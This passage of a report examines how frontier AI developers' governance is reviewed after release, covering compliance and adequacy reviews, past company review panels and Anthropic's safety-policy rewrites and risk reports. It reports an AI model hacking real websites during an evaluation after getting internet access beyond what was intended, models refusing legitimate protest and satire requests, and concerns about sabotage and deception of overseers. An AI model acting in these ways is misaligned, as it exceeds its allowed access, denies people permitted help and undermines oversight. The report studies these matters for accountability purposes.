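# Reviewing the governance of frontier AI developers after their models are released

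## What there is to review once a model is in use

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program, answer questions and carry out long tasks with little human help. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. No sharp line separates frontier developers from the rest of the industry. People often identify them by the computing power they use in training, but capability is a safer guide. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took no more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, interpreted this as bad news for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

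Frontier AI developers set up their boards, safety policies and reporting lines before anyone knows most of the consequences of their models. A governance review is a repeated check of those arrangements, and can cover structure, policy and conduct.

Structure means who controls the company: who elects and can dismiss the directors, whose interests they must weigh, what information they receive, and whether anyone outside management can stop a release. Some frontier developers have added bodies that most companies don't have, such as a trust that elects directors or a nonprofit committee that can halt a launch.

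The main policy to review is the safety framework, a developer's written account of how it identifies severe risks and what it will do about them. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A typical framework names capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training build a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company will have in place when a model reaches each threshold. METR found that all twelve frameworks covered accountability and how the company would update the text, but only nine included conditions for halting deployment and eight included conditions for halting development.

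Conduct means what the company does, including whether it ran the tests it promised, whether anyone with authority read the results, and whether those results ever changed a launch date. This is hard for outsiders to check because the evidence is in internal messages, access logs and the memories of staff.

Unlike a governance review, a model evaluation measures what one model can do or how it tends to behave. In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship, because the model too often strayed outside its intended scope, according to a Macedonian news report, Denar's *„ChatGPT“ го користат повеќе од 1,2 милијарди луѓе неделно*. Beyond that finding about the model, a governance reviewer would want to know who made the decision, under which rule, whether anyone could have overruled them, and whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the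 model.

### Why a check before release goes stale

The result of a check before release applies only to one version of a model, in one setting, at the company as it was at the time. Checking then still makes sense, because nobody outside the company has been harmed yet and stopping is least disruptive.

The number of users is the easiest change to measure. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to CTV News, and Denar reported more than 1.2 billion by the end of September, so the number grew by a third in seven months. A fault that harms one weekly user in a million would have hurt about 900 people a week in February and 1,200 in September, even if the model had not changed. A larger user base also includes more people who will try something no tester thought of.

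The models in use change. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, later that month. The tools a model can use matter as much as its version. One of OpenAI's thresholds for the most serious biological risk, which METR reproduces, depends on whether someone could connect a model to equipment and have it complete the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention. When better laboratory equipment comes on the market, whether a model meets this threshold can change even if the model hasn't.

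Some changes happen inside the company, where outsiders cannot see them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and they may give a model permissions that no customer's chatbot gets, such as reading private code, launching training runs and controlling other AI systems. By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had reported that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code.

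When a product is public, users complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. An internal system produces no such evidence. The company can also keep fine-tuning it and connecting it to other systems week by week without releasing numbered versions, so there may be no natural day on which to repeat the check. Kwon and Casper's most telling point is that internal use affects everything the company develops later. A model that helps design its successor shapes future products, so a company's customers can be safe today and still have reason to care. In September 2026, Anthropic conceded in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world cannot see what goes on inside AI labs. It proposed to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates computing power.

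A developer's owners, staff and rules also change. Palazzolo reported in *Why OpenAI's DevDay Looked Like Catch-Up* that at the end of September 2026 observers were studying Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, while OpenAI planned to raise $30 billion at a valuation of around $1.4 trillion. New owners bring new pressures, and a board that stood firm under earlier investors may give way. Staff leave, and sometimes nobody who remains knows why a rule exists. Companies also rewrite their rules, so a review that found no problems one year may refer to a text that no longer applies the next. By December 2025, Google DeepMind was on version 3.0 of its framework and OpenAI was on version 2.

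### Compliance and adequacy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of review that are easily confused. A compliance review checks whether the company did what its own framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is good enough for the risks.

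Imagine a developer called Larkfield. In its framework Larkfield undertakes to test every model for help with biological weapons before public release, and to publish a summary within thirty days. A reviewer finds the test, dated two weeks before launch, and the summary, which went up on day twenty-six. Larkfield passes its compliance review. But for four months before the launch its engineers had been running a version without safeguards, with permission to change the company's code and start training runs, and nobody had tested that version for anything, because the framework covers only public releases. Larkfield fails its adequacy review on that alone. (A company can manage the opposite as well, by writing an excellent framework and ignoring it.)

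Compliance is easier to check than adequacy, and a company can hardly object to a standard it wrote itself. But a company can also word its standard so loosely that it is hard to breach. Homewood and colleagues point to Anthropic's 2025 framework, which says the company "may also solicit external expert input" before it makes final decisions on capabilities and safeguards. The company complies with that clause whether or not it seeks any input, so a reader who takes compliance as evidence of safety is misled. Adequacy reviewers avoid this problem, but they have to say how much risk is too much. Experts disagree about that, and the company can dismiss the verdict as one more opinion.

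### Accountability, legitimacy and constituency

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This is narrower than the common use of the word for almost anything good about an institution, and it can be tested against a real case. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a journalist. The consequences range from public embarrassment to a fine or a veto, and they need only be possible. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, exposes a fault, and parliament applies the pressure. A companion paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, meaning a standard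 for praising or criticising how officials behave.

Much of what AI companies call accountability does not meet this definition. Publishing a risk report is not enough, because it does not by itself bring the company before a forum that can question it. Consulting the public in advance is not enough either, because accountability comes after a decision. Voluntary audits are a harder case. Bovens allows that an actor may take on the obligation voluntarily, but it must then feel bound by it and not free to give whatever account it pleases. A developer that can cancel its auditor's access next quarter is a borderline case. Even a forum with real powers has to find out who did what. Decisions pass through many people, and committee members leave before the results show, until an organisation's conduct becomes an "interplay between fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". Bovens calls this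 the problem of many hands.

Scholars disagree about whether customers count as a forum. In *Structuring a “Dense Complexity”* (2005), the administrative lawyer Jerry Mashaw argues that markets hold firms accountable, since producers answer to buyers for quality and price, and buyers punish them by leaving. He quotes Richard Mulgan, who calls this a misuse of the concept of accountability, which Mulgan takes to concern the right of owners or principals to instruct their agents and call them to account. With frontier developers, the bigger problem is that the people harmed may not be customers. If attackers use an AI model to break into a hospital's network, the hospital can't punish the developer by leaving if it never bought anything from it.

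Legitimacy is the rightfulness of holding and using power, which is different from competence or popularity. A properly elected government that governs badly is still legitimate in a way that a competent usurper is not. Mashaw summarizes the usual liberal view that a state acts illegitimately when it coerces people without their consent or erodes their capacity to consent. That view concerns governments, and applying it to companies requires some argument. A developer's customers consent, in a sense, when they sign up, but the other people its models affect have made no such agreement.

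A constituency is a defined group on whose behalf someone holds power, and which can grant or withdraw that power. Voters in a district are one, and so are a company's stockholders. People affected by a decision are a constituency only if it is clear who belongs to the group and they have some way of deciding together. Frontier models affect nearly everyone, and nobody keeps a list of who belongs. Bovens noticed a milder form of this problem in public agencies that try to answer to society at large through panels and interest groups. The forum they answer to often has no clear membership, and often it can't pass judgement or impose consequences.

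### Five questions for every case

Mashaw holds that the unqualified charge of being "unaccountable" is always false, because everybody answers to somebody for something. A useful critic has to specify who answers to whom, about what, through what process, by what standards and with what effects. *LAAF* (2026), a framework that extends Bovens's idea to applications of language models, has a similar list of five elements (actor, forum, standards, process and implications) and requires all five for accountability to exist.

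In a review of a frontier developer, the actor is always the developer, and the subject is its structure, policy or conduct. Process needs to be split into when the review happens and what the reviewer gets to read, because the company often controls both. That leaves five questions to ask.

1. What triggers the review? Homewood and colleagues distinguish ad hoc reviews, reviews on a fixed schedule and reviews that follow an event, which might be a new model, a rewritten policy or an accident. A schedule has the merit that nobody must first admit something is wrong.

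2. Who carries it out, and who chose and paid them? Auditors want to keep large clients, which tilts them towards kind findings, though they also have a reputation to lose. Employees know far more than any visitor and depend on the company for their salaries.

3. What may they see? Evidence comes in several depths: organisation charts and public statements, then internal reports, then interviews with staff, then the code and monitoring systems themselves. Someone with only the public documents can judge how a company intends to govern itself and not much else. Interviews have their own limits, since employees may hold back for fear of retaliation or because they expect nothing to change. For models in internal use, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, want developers to disclose information on capabilities, usage,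 safety mitigations and governance. It also matters what the reviewer may publish afterwards, because a redaction (material that someone removes before the public sees a document) can cover the finding that counts.

4. What standard do they apply? It may be the company's own framework, the reviewer's judgement of what the risks demand, or a law. These can overlap. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires large frontier developers to write a framework, publish it and comply with it, so a broken promise there can also be a breach of law.

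5. What follows from a bad finding? The options that Homewood and colleagues consider run from delaying nothing to holding back certain actions until the company complies in every area. Even the package they label "comprehensive" stops short of that, and asks for delays only until key areas are in order. Once a model is out, the choices depend on how the company released it. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can restrict it or switch it off. One that has let the public download the model cannot call the copies back, and any remedy has to fall on the company's next release, its policy or the people in charge.

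## Earlier review bodies: DeepMind Health's panel, Google's ethics council and Meta's Oversight Board

Technology companies invited outsiders to review them well before frontier AI developers had trusts or safety frameworks. DeepMind Health, Google and Meta each wrote the terms under which they were reviewed. DeepMind Health's panel lasted two and a half years, Google's ethics council lasted nine days, and Meta's Oversight Board is still operating.

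### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers, 2016 to 2018

In 2015, DeepMind, a London AI company that Google had bought the year before, began working with the Royal Free, a hospital trust in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). DeepMind built an app called Streams to alert clinicians when a blood test suggests acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function with few early symptoms. The app used a standard NHS algorithm, not machine learning, but to test it DeepMind received identifiable records on 1.6 million patients, under an agreement the trust had signed with Google's UK company.

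When DeepMind launched a health division in February 2016, it also announced a panel of nine outside reviewers. Mustafa Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, chose the members. He had not worked with any of them before, and he wanted people who would "yell at us". The members elected Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament, as chair.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) described its terms in its first annual report. Members worked unpaid and signed no non-disclosure agreements. They could talk freely to the press, set their own agenda and hire any expert without DeepMind's approval. Their one obligation was to publish a report each year. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. They spent £59,315, and DeepMind covered the difference. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Hetan Shah, then head of the Royal Statistical Society,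 urged other companies to do the same.

The panel used this freedom well when it commissioned a lawyer, Peter Wainman, to examine the patient records deal. DeepMind's legal responsibility depended largely on whether it was a "data controller", which decides how to use personal data, or a "data processor", which handles data on a controller's instructions. Wainman concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a processor, so any breach of data protection law was the hospital's responsibility. He also found that DeepMind had broken neither its contracts nor patients' confidence. The UK's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, ruled against the Royal Free the day before the panel published. Wainman did fault DeepMind for doing too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

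The panel also hired a security firm, First Base Technologies, to test the app, its connections to other systems and the data centre. First Base found eleven weaknesses, ten minor and one of medium severity, and the panel published the results in full. Huppert later asked Microsoft's health business whether it would allow the same. He recalls that it declined because it already knew its software was secure. Another consultant noticed that clinicians couldn't work the app's screen while wearing surgical gloves.

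Few outsiders learned how to interpret this. Quartz reported that even the reviewers seemed unsure how DeepMind used AI on health data. It also described the Commissioner's ruling as a finding against DeepMind, although she had ruled against the hospital.

The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel's second annual report (2018) is more interesting for governance than its first because the reviewers followed up on their own recommendations. They had asked DeepMind to publish its public-sector contracts with minimal redactions, and two new hospital contracts were now on its website. DeepMind had also dealt with the security weaknesses identified earlier. It had done much more to involve patients, although it paid members of its patient group in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which the panel thought unfair to the poorest.

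The reviewers then wrote twelve principles of their own, which went beyond the law and covered matters such as excessive profits and locking hospitals into one supplier's software. DeepMind agreed in advance that the panel would judge it against these principles every year. The panel had therefore taken on an adequacy review in addition to the compliance review in Wainman's legal opinion.

The panel's hardest questions were whether Alphabet, the holding company that owned both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and whether a new chief executive could drop them. The panel recommended that DeepMind find ways to make its public commitments hold through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners, even where no law required it to keep them.

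In *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018*, Dominic King (2018) promised wider user testing and said that ideas about the business model would follow. When the panel asked about promises that were not in any contract, he pointed to the contracts that legally bound DeepMind to the hospitals' instructions.

Five months later, on November 13, 2018, Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google. They said that patient data would stay under the hospitals' control, and did not mention the panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would end the panel. Suleyman had once promised to keep patient records separate from Google accounts and from Google's other products and services. According to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*, Google now maintained that it could process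 the data itself and still keep that promise, a position that the critic Julia Powles called "sleight of hand".

In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert, the panel's chair, calls the result "a mixed bag". He thinks the panel improved how DeepMind Health worked but didn't manage to show the public that the company was trustworthy. Journalists were used to sanitised reports, he says, so they read each criticism as a hint of something worse. He adds that the panel's best-known freedom, not having to sign a secrecy agreement, also limited it. Reviewers could hear anything about DeepMind, but people could not tell them what was happening at Alphabet, where such agreements applied, so the panel was badly placed to see a reorganisation coming. Neither of the teams that inherited the work has set up anything equivalent.

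The terms already seemed to be moving in the company's favour. In 2018 the reviewers accepted an honorarium of £6,157 a year, because unpaid work suited only people who could afford it. They also agreed that DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say on new members, and that DeepMind would get five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. None of this was sinister, and DeepMind needed some way to pick successors, but reviewers hoping for reappointment now had a reason to please the company.

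### Google's nine-day council

Google's next review body, as announced, was much weaker. On March 26, 2019, Kent Walker, the company's head of global affairs, named eight members of an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI researcher Joanna Bryson, the former diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. The council was to meet four times in 2019 to discuss hard cases under Google's AI principles, such as facial recognition, and Google planned to publish a summary. Walker mentioned no budget, no right to see documents and no decision that the council could make.

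*What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) reports that Google planned to give the council a draft policy on face recognition and have its members spend a whole day looking for faults in it. A day was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from them all year, so the council would have reviewed one policy seriously and covered very little else.

The council never met. AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019) reported that Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, turned down his seat within days. On April 1, Google employees published an open letter calling for Kay Cole James's removal over what they described as her anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ and anti-immigrant views. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's copy, *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019), lists 2,476 Googlers as its authors. MIT Technology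 Review noted a second controversial choice, Dyan Gibbens, whose company built autonomous systems for the defence industry. Thousands of employees had earlier protested against Google's work on drone imagery for the US Air Force.

On April 4 Google added a note to Walker's announcement. The company said the council "can't function as we wanted", so it was ending the council and would find other ways to get outside opinions. Google closed the council without removing James or defending her appointment.

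The dispute was about who should speak for the people whom Google's AI affects. Walker had promised "diverse perspectives", and the council did have some political range, with a conservative think tank president and a defence contractor among its members. The employees thought the seats should go to representatives of vulnerable communities, because those communities stood to suffer most from the technology. Both ideas of representation are reasonable, but they lead to different councils. Google had chosen the eight members by itself, without a stated procedure, so it could not cite one when people questioned its choice. Huppert raises the same problem about his own panel when he asks why the public should have trusted its members as "appropriate proxies".

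### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, was more careful. In 2018 it announced that it would create an outside body, later named the Oversight Board, to rule on what users may post. The Board took its first cases in October 2020. According to its paper *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, people inside the company had come to accept that executives should not make such consequential decisions alone.

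Under the Oversight Board's charter, Facebook chose the first co-chairs and then chose the other founding members jointly with them. A committee of the Board selects later members, and the trustees of a separate trust appoint them. The Board had 20 members as of July 2026 (Oversight Board, 2026). The trustees can dismiss a member for misconduct but not for a ruling. Meta pays into the trust, and the trust pays the Board, so Meta does not pay members directly.

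Meta must carry out all of the Board's rulings on individual posts. The Board checks whether a decision to remove a post or leave it up fitted Meta's policies, values and human rights commitments, and it can overturn that decision. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* divides these rulings into standard decisions, expedited decisions for emergencies, and summary decisions for cases where Meta changes its mind after the Board picks the case. Meta must also reply to the Board's recommendations on broader matters, including Meta's rules, its enforcement systems and the policy questions it refers to the Board, but it can refuse them.

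A ruling from September 2026 shows how the Board uses its two powers together. Infostart's *Hamis AI-videók* (2026) describes two videos made or altered with AI. One attributed invented remarks about refugees to a Scottish politician. The other mocked a Muslim woman who had given a television interview about menstrual health education. Meta had left the politician's video up, partly because none of its trusted partners had flagged it, and had automatically closed a complaint about the other. The Board ordered Meta to take both down. It also found the company's rules on such material consistently and fundamentally inadequate, and recommended broader rules and faster handling of complaints that involve signs of AI manipulation. Meta had to remove the videos, but it did not have to adopt the recommendations, only respond to them within sixty days.

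By July 2026 the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). Meta moderates an enormous number of posts, and the Board issues only about 35 binding decisions a year, so the Board's practical influence depends mostly on its recommendations. Meta has adopted about 75% of them by the Board's own count, which includes partial adoptions and gives a clearer notice to users the same weight as a change to a core policy.

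The Board had little influence over Meta's biggest recent policy change. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began to dismantle the company's US fact-checking programme and relaxed its restrictions on speech about immigration and gender identity. The Board rebuked Meta three months later, in April. Meta did later ask the Board for its opinion on extending the replacement for fact-checking, a system of notes written by users, to other countries.

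Meta's funding of the Board raises an obvious doubt about the Board's independence. A trust stops Meta from punishing a ruling by taking back what it has already paid, but it can't make Meta pay again. In 2024 Meta pledged at least $30 million a year for three years. In April 2026, while the Board was ruling on Meta's decisions, the newsletter Platformer reported that the company was considering dropping it. Engadget's *Meta isn't setting its Oversight Board free just yet* reported that Meta had paid only half of a reduced sum for 2028, while a Meta spokesperson said that "nothing has changed". On May 28 the Board announced new money to keep it running through 2028. CNA's *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028* says that the Board did not disclose the amount, while Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*, citing Reuters, puts it at $13 million.

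The Board's members can reply that they still rule against Meta, as the September cases show. These rulings are good evidence that Meta doesn't dictate verdicts, but weaker evidence about which subjects the Board would avoid to secure its next grant. Outsiders have no easy way to find that out.

### What decided how long they lasted

DeepMind and Meta funded their own reviewers, while Google's council was unpaid, according to Futurism. All three companies could end their review arrangements without anyone's permission, but ending some would cause more trouble than ending others.

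The DeepMind panel's remit covered only one division. Once that division no longer existed, the panel had nothing to review, and nobody had to argue for abolishing it. Google's council had produced no work that anyone would miss, and after the letter it was more embarrassing to keep than to close. Meta would find it harder to close its Oversight Board quietly, because the Board has a public record of rulings, a staff, money in trust and users with appeals under way. Those things may have helped the Board survive the spring of 2026, though Meta's reasons for renewing its funding aren't public.

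Binding power seems to have mattered less than one might expect. DeepMind's reviewers could not give it orders, yet DeepMind published contracts and fixed software because they asked. DeepMind did not protect them from Alphabet, and as a subsidiary it may not have been able to. Meta agreed to obey the Oversight Board on individual posts, where losing a case does it little harm, but kept the right to refuse on rules that shape its whole business. Three cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they suggest that a company will readily let outsiders make the final decision when it has little at stake.

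### Copying the Board for AI

The Oversight Board would like to work for companies other than Meta. But Meta had declined to let it do so, according to GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI*, a summary of Engadget's reporting from spring 2026. In *What We're Working on Next*, Carozza (2026) announced that the Board would focus particularly on AI and on young people that year.

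Meta's Oversight Board has turned to research, and in July 2026 it tested ten models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta itself (Engadget, *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression*). Researchers in Australia asked the models for things like protest materials and satire about particular governments. The models were more likely to advise against protest when the government restricted speech, and they often cited that country's laws as a reason to refuse, although those laws did not apply in Australia. The Board said that Meta had "no role in this research". It recommended that AI companies disclose, before release and regularly afterwards, government requests that affect what their models produce, but no company has to reply. On October 1, 2026, the Board followed up with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent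 Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right*.

Yoshino and Lemos have set out the fullest version of the proposal. They want frontier developers to create independent bodies that decide specific cases and publish their reasons. Each body's funding should be irrevocable, and its members should come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms, and be removable only for cause. The company should have to respond publicly to every decision and recommendation. Yoshino and Lemos contrast this with Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which they praise as innovative but consider far too opaque.

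Both of them sit on the Oversight Board, so they are recommending their own institution, and they admit that it is "far from perfect". Their list is still useful because it goes further than what Meta gave them. Irrevocable funding would have prevented the Board's anxiety that spring. It might not have saved the DeepMind panel, which lost the work it reviewed rather than its funding. A developer's reviewers would also need a remit that covered the work wherever the company moved it.

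The harder problem is what such a body would rule on. Content moderation divides into cases in which somebody objects to a post and the company can take it down or put it back. Some AI disputes are similar, such as when a company closes a user's account. But Yoshino and Lemos worry most about attacks on critical infrastructure, biological weapons and autonomous systems that escape democratic control, and the decisions that affect these risks don't arrive as cases. A developer's decision to give an untested model access to its own code could affect all of them, but no user sees it happen and nobody can appeal. Reviewers would have to look for such decisions themselves. They would need the kind of access to code, contracts and data centres that DeepMind gave its panel, as well as the authority to stop something expensive, and none of the three bodies had both.

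## How Anthropic reviews and rewrites its own safety policy

Anthropic's safety framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary document about catastrophic risks, such as AI that helps someone build biological weapons or that sabotages the company running it. Anthropic published the first version in September 2023 and the ninth, version 3.4, by July 2026. Five of the nine came out in 2026. Anthropic writes the policy, does most of the checking itself, and needs only its board's approval to change the text, whereas DeepMind Health let its reviewers write their own principles and do the judging.

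### The first policy and its first self-review

The original Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) consisted of if-then promises that tied capability thresholds to sets of safeguards called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 was the baseline, ASL-3 added stronger protection against misuse and theft, and Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew what more capable models would look like. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if the safeguards weren't ready in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI.

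In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this text with version 2.0 and published a short review of how well it had followed the old version. Anthropic admits four shortfalls in the review, which it keeps in its public log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026).

| What Anthropic admitted | What it did about it |
|---|---|
| It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. | It extended the interval to six months. |
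| It replaced the tasks that the policy named for testing autonomy, and did not update the policy. | It clarified the wording and stopped naming evaluations in advance. |
| Some tests left out basic ways of drawing out a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times. | It began to track these gaps. |
| Tests in one area were not designed to leave the sixfold margin the policy called for between current models and dangerous ones. | It dropped the fixed margin and asked for informal estimates. |

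Anthropic judged that all four cases posed minimal risk, which seems right. A test that finishes three days late harms nobody. The company also had a decent argument for the longer interval, since the three-month cycle had pushed its teams to test often when they should have been improving their methods. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to fit what it had already done. This isn't necessarily bad faith, because the first draft of a new kind of document will contain mistakes. But Anthropic judged compliance and adequacy together, and an outside reviewer would probably have judged them separately.

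The two revisions of 2025 were smaller. In March, version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic built models at the current one. Version 2.2, which took effect on May 14, no longer required ASL-3 security to stop theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards that same month. It reasoned that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to trick the safeguards than to steal the model. The argument is reasonable, but a reviewer would still want to know why Anthropic introduced the exemption just as the standard began to apply.

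### The February 2026 rewrite

One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached this threshold, but conceded that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised to do whether or not the model crossed the threshold, and replaced the whole policy two weeks after its decision about the model.

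Anthropic (2026) explained why in its announcement of version 3.0. The old policy had pushed it to build better filters against biological weapons, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks. But the thresholds had turned out far more ambiguous than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available by the time such trials finish. Governments had been slow to act, and some of the safeguards that the higher levels seemed to need were more than any single company could put in place. RAND, an American research institute, had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

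Anthropic considered defining the upper safety levels so that it could easily comply with them, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. It chose instead to rewrite the policy before its models reached those levels.

Anthropic justifies the rewrite in the policy itself with an argument about collective action. If a careful developer pauses and its rivals do not, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, the careful one loses its ability to do research on the most capable models, and the world may end up less safe than if nobody had paused. The old RSP committed Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever anyone else did, but society is affected by the total risk from all developers. Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes has not yet arisen. Every other developer can also make the same argument, and if they all accepted it,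 nobody would pause.

The new policy has two columns. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and the other recommends what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic does not commit to doing alone. The company's own plans appear in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it describes as "not hard commitments" and on which it grades its progress. In February 2026, for instance, Anthropic set itself the goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties that it ran between April and September. Anthropic set the goal, designed the comparison and marked the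 result itself, but the goal is specific enough that an outsider could check it.

Anthropic's policy still includes some duties to delay, which are set out in an appendix. Anthropic will delay development and deployment if it has a highly capable model, has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument and its own protections are weaker than theirs. Anthropic admits that in many cases it won't have enough information to tell whether these conditions apply, so the duties will rarely bind it. In April it added a reminder that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

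Critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. In October 2026 the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included it in a list of complaints about Anthropic, because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when the company cannot give enough assurance about risk. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), Amodei answered with a list of sacrifices Anthropic had made, including aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying its Mythos model. The Anthropic employee who led the rewrite had expected the criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published on the day of the change, the employee pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also conceded that people could easily have got the impression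 that Anthropic could not back out of its commitments.

Anthropic broke no rule, because it changed the policy through the process the policy allowed. But people had given the company credit for promising to stop, and it withdrew that promise before anyone could see whether it would keep it. GovAI also worries that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. This is plausible because, by Anthropic's own account, rivals copied its first policy, which it had hoped would start a "race to the top".

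### How Anthropic produces a risk report

In exchange, the new policy requires more disclosure, mainly through risk reports. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must publish one every three to six months. Each report describes the risks as they stood on a "coverage date" no more than 30 days before publication. The August 2026 report had a coverage date of July 15. It was 186 pages long and came out on August 14, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2* (2026), so Anthropic used the full 30 days.

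A report must cover every model in public use. It must also cover internal models whose risks of misalignment or of automating AI research significantly exceed those in earlier reports, and any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The August report described an unreleased system, Model 2, that was somewhat more capable than any model Anthropic was selling, so the policy covers some internal deployment that a check before release can miss. If an important model appears between reports, Anthropic must analyze it separately. For an internal model, the analysis is due within 30 days of Anthropic's own decision that the model poses significantly greater risks.

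The approval process has four steps.

1. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments as well.
3. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, read the draft along with the criticism. They decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans for development or deployment go ahead.
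4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of financially disinterested trustees that elects a majority of the board.

Ordinarily, the directors and trustees learn of a decision after the CEO has made it. They must approve the report only if a "marginal risk analysis", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that other developers would create anyway, plays a major role in the decision to proceed. This requirement is sensible because a company could use that argument to excuse almost anything. But the policy does not specify who decides whether the argument played a major role, and a CEO could avoid the extra vote by justifying the decision on other grounds.

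In each report, Anthropic must also disclose noteworthy departures from the safeguards it described in the previous one, explain its decisions since then to put important models into internal use, and list the goals it missed. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed an embarrassing lapse in which it had run 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months while its biological weapons filters were off, and it corrected a risk rating it had published in February (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi wrote that he had been wrong to doubt the value of these reports, since Anthropic was revealing a lot that it did not have to.

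He also pointed to a failure in the company's monitoring. In one evaluation the AI had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to search its past records. A fixed schedule guarantees a report every few months, but the report can cover only what the company has noticed.

As an unusual check on the draft report, Anthropic gave a copy of its model Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes, The Next Web reported, and began its review by acknowledging its conflict of interest as an Anthropic product. Few human reviewers could search that much material so fast, but Anthropic trained the model, and the report was partly about whether such models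 can deceive the company.

### When outsiders must review the report

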